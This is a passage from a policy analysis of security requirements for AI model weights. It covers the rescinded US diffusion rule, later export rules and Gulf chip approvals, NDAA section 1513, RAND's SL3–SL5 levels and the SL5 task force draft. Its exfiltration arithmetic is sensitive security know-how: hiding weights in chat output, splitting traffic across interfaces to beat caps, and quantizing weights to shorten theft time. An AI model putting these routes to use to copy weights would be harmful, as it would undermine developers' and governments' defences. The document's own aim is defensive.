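The host also had to examine every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly. For each one, it had to work out the rate at which the interface needed to send out data, monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If the cap still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow API, which accepts only a small set of defined requests. The host had to review that API and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

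For a terabyte of weights, the six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, which even a modest chat service would exceed. If 1,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, and a token takes up four bytes, the service sends out 200 kilobytes a second, or a terabyte in about 58 days. This output is ordinary text, but an intruder who controlled the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in it. Most commercial models would therefore have needed the stricter treatment.

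A cap on output works even if the intruder has a valid login, so it is useful against attackers who can forge logins, as Storm-0558 did. However, BIS applied the six-month threshold to each interface separately. Ten interfaces each just below it could together release a terabyte in about 18 days. An intruder who took over the host's management systems might also be able to raise the caps, and a cap on network traffic would not stop a technician from carrying a drive out of the building.

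### Named countries without a named level of skill

The US rule barred anyone who had worked for the government, military or an intelligence service of China, or of another country on the arms-embargo list, from unescorted access to the data centre. Former employees of companies based in those countries needed extra checks for continuing ties.

The diffusion rule required a vetting plan for everyone with access to the host's systems, and a programme for detecting insider threats. But its explicit exclusions applied only to unescorted access to the data centre. Microsoft's engineers in China had worked on Defense Department systems under escort, and a host might have argued that the rule allowed a similar arrangement.

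BIS also required a host to be free of foreign control or influence linked to the embargoed countries and to report all but very small investments from them. The host had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies headquartered in those countries. These conditions could have kept an intelligence service from gaining access to a host through its owners or suppliers, but a host could meet them and still have an unpatched server.

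For other kinds of attack, the host had to do its own threat analysis. Its security plan had to consider an adversary's "capabilities, intentions, and opportunity", the weaknesses in its own systems, and the probability and consequences of an attack. BIS did not specify how many people or how much money the host should assume an adversary had, so a host could have planned only for a cheap operation and not for a top-priority one. An assessor could have questioned that choice but had no minimum to enforce.

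Because the rule was an export control, it also did little to protect models kept in the United States. A developer that rented machines in Virginia or Texas could store its weights there without meeting the conditions, even if the same intelligence services wanted them.

### Withdrawal and the rule that followed

BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the requirements on baseline security, AI-specific security and staff. Most of the rule's other requirements were due on 15 May 2025. On 13 May 2025, the government announced that it was rescinding the whole rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

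The text, including its requirement for an annual FedRAMP High attestation, remained in the federal regulations for another 18 months, although the government had said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule through a new one that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule removed the export control on model weights and the validated end-user scheme for data centres. The rule's main control on data centres requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. The exporter must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data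 centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the duty applies not only to exporters but also to data-centre operators that had no part in importing the chips, including US companies. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority to impose all of these requirements, since a bill that would have expanded its powers over remote access did not become law.

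Better customer checks could make it harder for a Chinese company to rent a large cluster in secret, but they would do much less to protect one tenant's weights from another. An intelligence service looking for a cross-tenant flaw may need only one account and one rented machine, which is far below the threshold. It can open the account through a company in a country that is not on the list.

### Approvals for data centres in the Gulf

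In November 2025 the US government allowed G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was still "engaging" with the companies about those requirements at the time.

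"Rigorous" could mean an annual certification, a serious red-team test or careful records of where each chip is, and these would protect weights to very different degrees. A developer considering one of these data centres should ask to see the conditions themselves and any evidence of compliance the company has given BIS.

In July 2026 BIS made exports to the UAE easier and published a list of recipients that could get advanced chips there without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names the eight US companies on it: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their subsidiaries also qualify. Anthropic is not among the eight, though it rents computing power from several of them.

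BIS also approved G42 and Core42 for 270 days. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, and they must then become US companies or apply again, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. Other companies in the UAE can apply for a case-by-case decision that takes account of their compliance capabilities and track record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* described this process as newly established but undefined.

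The US government has sensible reasons to trust companies it knows, since it can investigate a US company more easily than a foreign one and has more ways to punish it. But a good export record mainly shows that a company keeps its chips away from prohibited users. A host can know exactly where every chip is and still fail to notice an intruder copying a model's weights. All eight US companies also got the same approval, so a developer can't use it to tell which of them has the best security.

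### The Defense Department's framework for AI security

In section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must protect model weights, source code and training methods, among other things, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies. Companies that store or host these systems under a contract with the department will have to follow the framework.

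The framework must cover insiders, suppliers, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Congress told the department to build on NIST's publications and on the department's own programme for checking contractors' security, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must add the finished framework to CMMC and to its purchasing rules, which would make it binding on contractors.

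Section 1513 comes closer than the certifications to describing an attacker. Under the heading "Highly capable cyber threat actors", it requires the department to use risk assessments and threat reporting to give priority to the most capable AI systems, which may interest such attackers most. The strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence work and military command.

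That comparison gives the department a demanding reference point, but the department still faces difficult choices about how to assess contractors. It could make the strictest tier another long list of controls for assessors to check one at a time. It could also require contractors to pass a live exercise in which testers imitate a particular state's attackers. Congress asked for "metrics for measuring progress and effectiveness", and counting completed controls would be much easier than measuring how well a host resists attack.

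The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against its drawbacks, including slower AI development. Doing so could stop officials from adding controls that take up engineers' time and do little to hinder an intruder. But it may also lead them to favour cheap measures over those that work against a state, because the cost of separate machines or extra guards is easy to calculate, while the theft they might prevent is uncertain.

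The framework applies only to companies with a relevant Defense Department contract. It would not directly bind a host that serves only commercial customers, even if a developer keeps another copy of the same weights there. The department could reduce this problem by making the developer responsible for every copy.

Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework, but it required a progress update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026.

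### What developers can borrow for their own contracts

The table sets the main government demands beside OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, an example of what a very large developer can obtain.

| Demand | Evidence required | Attacker described | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule's conditions for weights | Annual attestation based on FedRAMP High, and a physical break-in test | Certain countries, with no level of skill or budget | Rescinded without enforcement |
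| UAE list of approved recipients | A place on the list, or a case-by-case review that includes the compliance record | The main concern is diversion and misuse of US technology | In force since July 2026 |
| Section 1513 | For the department to decide, building on NIST publications and CMMC | "Highly capable cyber threat actors" | Law since December 2025 |
| OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave | SOC 2, ISO and an attached list; OpenAI may also test the systems | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 set no minimum attacker | Private agreement |

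The contract gives OpenAI the right to attack the host's systems itself, which the diffusion rule did not give developers. But much of the diffusion rule is more specific about weights than SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and a developer can copy those parts without waiting for a government. For example, it could ask its host for dedicated machines, caps on output, physical break-in tests and an annual attestation from an assessor with FedRAMP High experience.

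The contract should fix the weaknesses at the same time. The output limit should apply to all interfaces together, and changing it should require approval from both the developer and the host, so that one stolen login isn't enough to change it. Staff checks should cover people who work remotely or under escort. The contract should also specify the attacker, for example by requiring an exercise designed to imitate a standard state operation in RAND's OC4 class. A host that refuses to promise it would withstand such an operation could still agree to the exercise and to repairing what the testers find.

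Hosts would object to some of these terms. Dedicated machines can stand idle when the developer doesn't need them, and tight transfer caps can delay an urgent move to another data centre. Excluding people because of a former employer could conflict with employment law in some countries and would turn away many trustworthy engineers. A developer that wants such terms will probably have to pay for them, and a small developer may do better with a host that already provides them to a larger customer.

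Private contracts cannot provide some of the protections needed against states. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies face threats from states that no company can deal with alone. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Gekker and colleagues also propose that governments share classified information about threats, pay for protections that companies cannot justify commercially, and help adapt staff vetting to sensitive AI work. Hosts most need help with vetting, because they can check a technician's references and criminal record but cannot search intelligence files to find out whether a foreign service has already approached that person.

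## Security requirements written against state attackers

Most certifications start with a list of controls and let the host decide which attackers those controls should stop. To write its security levels, RAND instead listed the ways someone could steal model weights, asked experts which attackers could use each one, and chose measures to match. The non-profit SL5 Task Force has since begun to turn the highest level into a standard for AI data centres.

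### How RAND matched measures to attackers

RAND lists 38 attack routes, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to an armed break-in. For each route, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation by each class of attacker would succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic security. If the chance was above about 20%, the security level for that class generally had to include a defence against that route.

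The experts estimated that the most capable attackers in OC3, the class for criminal groups and insiders, had a 60–80% chance of bribing an employee or otherwise winning their cooperation, so SL3 already needs defences against bribery. They gave the same attackers at most a 20% chance of getting one of their own people hired, compared with 40–60% for a standard state operation (OC4) and over 80% for a top-priority one (OC5). A company can reasonably spend little on preventing such hires if it worries only about criminals, but not if it holds something states want.

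Eight of the 38 routes were out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. A list of controls based on the attacks that companies commonly suffer would probably miss some of those eight. The estimates are only averages of opinion, and RAND warned that they might be too low because most of the top states' operations never become public.

### The steps from SL3 to SL5

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. These are some of the main additions:

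| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few central locations, on machines that no other organization uses | A separate set-up in its own room | A completely isolated network, or a sealed module that runs the model but cannot release the weights |
| Limit on output | About 1% of the weights' size a year for researchers who run their own code | About 5% a year across all network connections, enforced by hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |
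| Physical security | At least two locked doors or checkpoints | Guards and electronic systems on every route in, and no phones nearby | Several armed guards, and frequent inspections for planted devices |
| Staff | Background checks, repeated every six months for people with sensitive access | Checks like those for US nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

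The SL3 output limit is the lowest percentage because it applies to only one kind of access, while the SL4 limit covers everything that leaves over a network.

Each independent layer must protect the weights even if every other layer has failed, and red teams test each one separately. If an attacker had a 50% chance of defeating any one layer, two layers would stop 75% of attempts, four would stop about 94%, and eight would stop 99.6%. But real layers often share a weakness. If an intelligence service recruits an administrator who can switch off three of the eight, only five remain.

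RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since set out SL3 in full. It adapts 262 controls from NIST SP 800-53 to counter 31 attack routes, and RAND designed them so that a developer could put them in place within six to 12 months. FedRAMP High has more controls, at 410, but RAND chose its list specifically to protect model weights from organized criminals and insiders, so the number of controls is a poor guide to which attackers a list would stop.

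SL4 is the first level at which RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide enough isolation, though a specially arranged service might. The developer would also need about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level attacks. RAND's benchmark for this level includes FedRAMP High, but it requires only equivalent controls, not the authorization itself.

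One option RAND proposed for SL5 is a sealed hardware module that stores the weights, runs the model and has no command for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. In 2026, experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for weights as the eighth most important priority in AI security, so the work was still unfinished.

RAND expected some of the measures to take years and to need help from the national security community. Government specialists could, for example, name trustworthy hardware suppliers, advise on tamper-proof enclosures and help protect key staff from foreign intelligence services. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, staff checks and buildings, so that the government and industry could use SL5 protection if they later decided they needed it.

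RAND did not intend its benchmarks as a standard for assessors, and assessors could not apply some parts as written. For example, the sealed module has to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but this US standard for encryption hardware has only four levels.

### What the SL5 draft standard adds

The Security Level 5 (SL5) task force is trying to write more precise requirements. Its participants include data-centre operators, chip providers and people from AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips. With these in place, a developer should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

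The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, so it keeps the catalogue's controls and adds instructions to them. Many of those controls have blanks, such as one that requires an organization to identify and authenticate "organization-defined devices" before they connect. The draft fills this blank with the AI chips that use the most sensitive weights, and adds that the chips must be able to prove which firmware they are running.

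The developer would run its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Staff could reach it only from specially built rooms without windows or wireless devices. Machines on this network that read the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves". Each enclave would have to stay within one site, and no network link could join two enclaves directly. Enclaves would run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers, and AI models doing research, could try out new code elsewhere on the isolated network.

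This design would remove many of the systems that attackers have used against cloud providers. An attacker who forged a login, as Storm-0558 did, would have no outside connection to use it through. A host also could not manage the machines remotely from its ordinary cloud. Isolation would still leave some risk, because RAND's list of attack routes includes ways into isolated networks.

In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the AI chips, so an intruder who takes over that processor may be able to read the model's weights. Under the draft, the AI chip controls which parts of its memory the server can reach, and not even an administrator can override this. The chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it to do the calculation, and encrypts the result before the server can access it.

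An intruder might still combine permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. The chip could prevent this by checking the order, or the developer could check larger blocks of operations, each as a whole, and allow only those. Chip designers need to know these requirements before they finalize a design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not yet meet them.

**Screened staff and two-person rules.** The developer would give every job one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the developer would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in the two most sensitive levels and their references would also have verified interviews. Employees at more sensitive levels would accept more restrictions, such as reporting foreign contacts and giving notice of travel.

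Only people at the top level could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights or their encryption keys would also need approval from two people. A host's repair technician who lacked the top level would need a constant escort, who would have to log everything the technician did. But the draft does not explicitly require the escort to understand the repair. Escorts' lack of technical understanding was the weakness in Microsoft's use of them for its engineers in China.

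To check its supply chain, the developer would test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware. It would also inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Every link between sites would need at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw or hidden weakness in one would not expose the traffic.

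### Five requirements beside FedRAMP High

FedRAMP High includes controls on most of these subjects. The codes in the table are their numbers in SP 800-53.

| SL5 draft | Nearest FedRAMP High control | What the older control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave | SC-7(10): prevent information from being taken out, and test this | The method, so a host may rely on monitoring software that a skilled intruder can evade |
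| Each enclave stays on one site, with no direct network link to another | SC-7(21): isolate chosen parts of the system | Which parts to isolate, and how strongly; a firewall or virtual machine may be enough |
| AI chips run only signed code and keep the server out of protected memory | SI-7(15): check the signatures of chosen software before installing it | Which software this covers, and whether the server can read the chip's memory |
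| Five levels of staff checks, repeated every 13 to 18 months | PS-3: screen people before giving them access, and rescreen them | How far the checks should go to find ties to a foreign intelligence service |
| Physical inspection of critical hardware, with methods such as X-rays | SR-10: inspect chosen components for tampering | Which components to inspect, and whether to look inside them |

A host could go further than FedRAMP High requires and meet SC-7(10) with a hardware limit. But if a host used only monitoring software, an assessor would have no clear grounds to fail it, even if a state could get past the software. The SL5 draft would give the assessor those grounds.

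The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also lets the developer choose how fast data may leave an enclave and how often to test that limit, according to the size of its model and the threat it expects. A later version could set a minimum. Without one, a developer could install a limit that was far too loose and still claim to meet the requirement.

### How long a slow link would delay a thief

If an enclave held 2 terabytes of weights and its outgoing link were limited to 100 kilobytes a second, copying the weights out through that link would take about 231 days.

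However, a thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Models often work well with each weight stored in only four bits, so the thief could compress a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size before copying it, which would cut the time from 231 days to about 58. Part of a model might also be useful. RAND therefore advises developers to set limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to 23 days. Storm-0558 had access to some of its victims' mailboxes for longer than that, at least six weeks.

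RAND's own limits are much stricter than the illustrative link:

| Limit on 2 terabytes of weights | Time to copy everything | Time to copy a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 23 days |
| SL4: 5% of the weights' size a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 3 years and 4 months | 4 months |

For a model this small, the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes is higher than the SL4 limit. An SL5 site has to meet both, so the SL4 limit still applies to its network connections. The SL5 limit also covers drives and documents that people carry out.

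A strict output limit makes it harder to sell access to a model. If each user receives 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token, a link that carries 100 kilobytes a second can serve 500 people at once, but RAND's SL4 limit would allow only about 16 per enclave. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and not much of a burden, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

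The SL5 draft is meant mainly for a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. The model can read and write enormous amounts inside the enclave and send out only its conclusions. It could also send out a plan for an experiment for a less capable model to carry out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that limiting outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs. If that stops being true, the developer will need another defence.

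Even then, the limit only buys time for defenders to find the intruder.

### NIST's AI guidance and the Common Criteria

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI systems, also based on SP 800-53. They are voluntary and meant for many kinds of organization that develop or use AI, which can adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them. This flexibility makes sense for a retailer with a customer-service chatbot, which would gain little from armed guards. But a host could follow the overlays without preparing for a state attacker, so a buyer would have to ask which suggestions it adopted and why.

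Another NIST publication, the draft SP 800-239, may matter more for hosts. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, it covers threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. It divides responsibility between the operator, the tenants and the model's owner, with more emphasis on the operator. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. The draft is voluntary for private companies, though earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts, including SP 800-53 through FedRAMP.

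The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, rates products by the strength of attacker they can resist. Evaluators look for ways to break a product and score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take. To pass the most demanding vulnerability analysis, a product must resist attackers with "high" attack potential. Buyers can see what kind of effort the product withstood in testing, which they can't learn from a SOC 2 report.

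This works best for something small and stable, such as the chip in a bank card. The result applies to one version in one configuration, while a data centre's software and staff change all the time. "High" also does not correspond to one of RAND's classes, and evaluators do not spend $1 billion trying to break a product. A host could still choose highly rated products for its most important components, such as the devices that store encryption keys.

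### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough. In their draft, they suggest that developers may need classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement, or new laws. They also ask whether state laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they propose, and how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

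The draft also leaves open whether even several encryption devices in a row would protect a long-distance link between sites from the most capable states. For now, it requires the developer to use encrypted drives to move any data that exceeds an enclave's speed limit. This could rule out training one model across several sites, which normally involves frequent, large data transfers.

The paper mentions one speculative way around this, in which sites exchange updates on physical drives once a day. If each update were 2 terabytes, the drives would carry as much data as a continuous link of about 185 megabits per second. That is substantial, but each site would have to work for a day without the others' results, and nobody has shown that a leading model could be trained well this way.

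The draft also requires developers to screen all incoming data for material designed to sabotage a model, though nobody has a reliable way to detect it. Finally, it is unclear whether chips with the required features will be available in time.

### Cost, slower research and feasibility

SL5 would be expensive, and the draft contains no estimate of the price. SL5 would require specially built rooms, shielded racks, chips with new security features, and two trusted people for tasks that normally need one. It could slow research, because engineers often learn by changing a few lines of code and running them immediately, which they could not do inside an enclave. A developer that adopted SL5 too early might fall behind a less careful rival, whose weights would then be more valuable to steal.

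The task force's main reply is that developers should prepare now and decide later which models are dangerous or valuable enough to need the full protection. They would pay early only for things that take years, and most research could continue outside the enclaves. This is a reasonable way to limit the cost, but the preparation is itself expensive, and a developer might put off switching to the full protection when a competitor was close behind.

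There is no public evidence that any commercial site meets SL5. In 2024 RAND considered this impossible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could already build SL5 sites for running trained models, using proven technologies. In this design, devices physically limit data to flowing in one direction, and engineers check the most important components with mathematical proofs.

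These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these limits make them unsuitable for many other uses. The proposal covers running finished models but not training them. RAND next recommends detailed design and prototyping. The claim rests on engineering judgement until someone builds a site and lets a capable team attack it.

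### What a claim of SL5 compliance would be worth

SL5 could become a checklist too, since the draft uses the same catalogue of controls as FedRAMP and an assessor could check them one at a time. Under the current text, the developer's chief security officer or the site's security manager would certify the site themselves, though Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. Buyers would learn almost nothing from a label that any site could award itself.

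Some of the requirements, however, would provide better evidence than a signature. An outside engineer can measure how much data a cable carries without relying on what the site's staff say. To check that the cable is the only way out, testers can start inside the enclave and try to send out a large file of random numbers in place of the weights. The site fails if the file gets out faster than the limit should allow. RAND's SL4 benchmark already includes both automated and manual attempts of this kind.

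Evidence about staff would be much weaker. An assessor can confirm that a company conducted every interview on time, but not that the interviews would have exposed a trained foreign agent. The two-person rule helps if one employee is disloyal, but not if an intelligence service recruits both people.

A buyer should therefore ask for the results behind each part of the claim and for a red-team exercise designed to match top-priority state operations. Passing that exercise would be good evidence that the site could stop most lesser attackers, but it would leave considerable doubt about the strongest.

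A developer can also adopt individual measures without waiting for the standard. For example, even a cloud host that will never reach SL5 could use hardware to limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the developer's unreleased models, and let outsiders test that limit. This would make theft over the network much slower, but it would not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.
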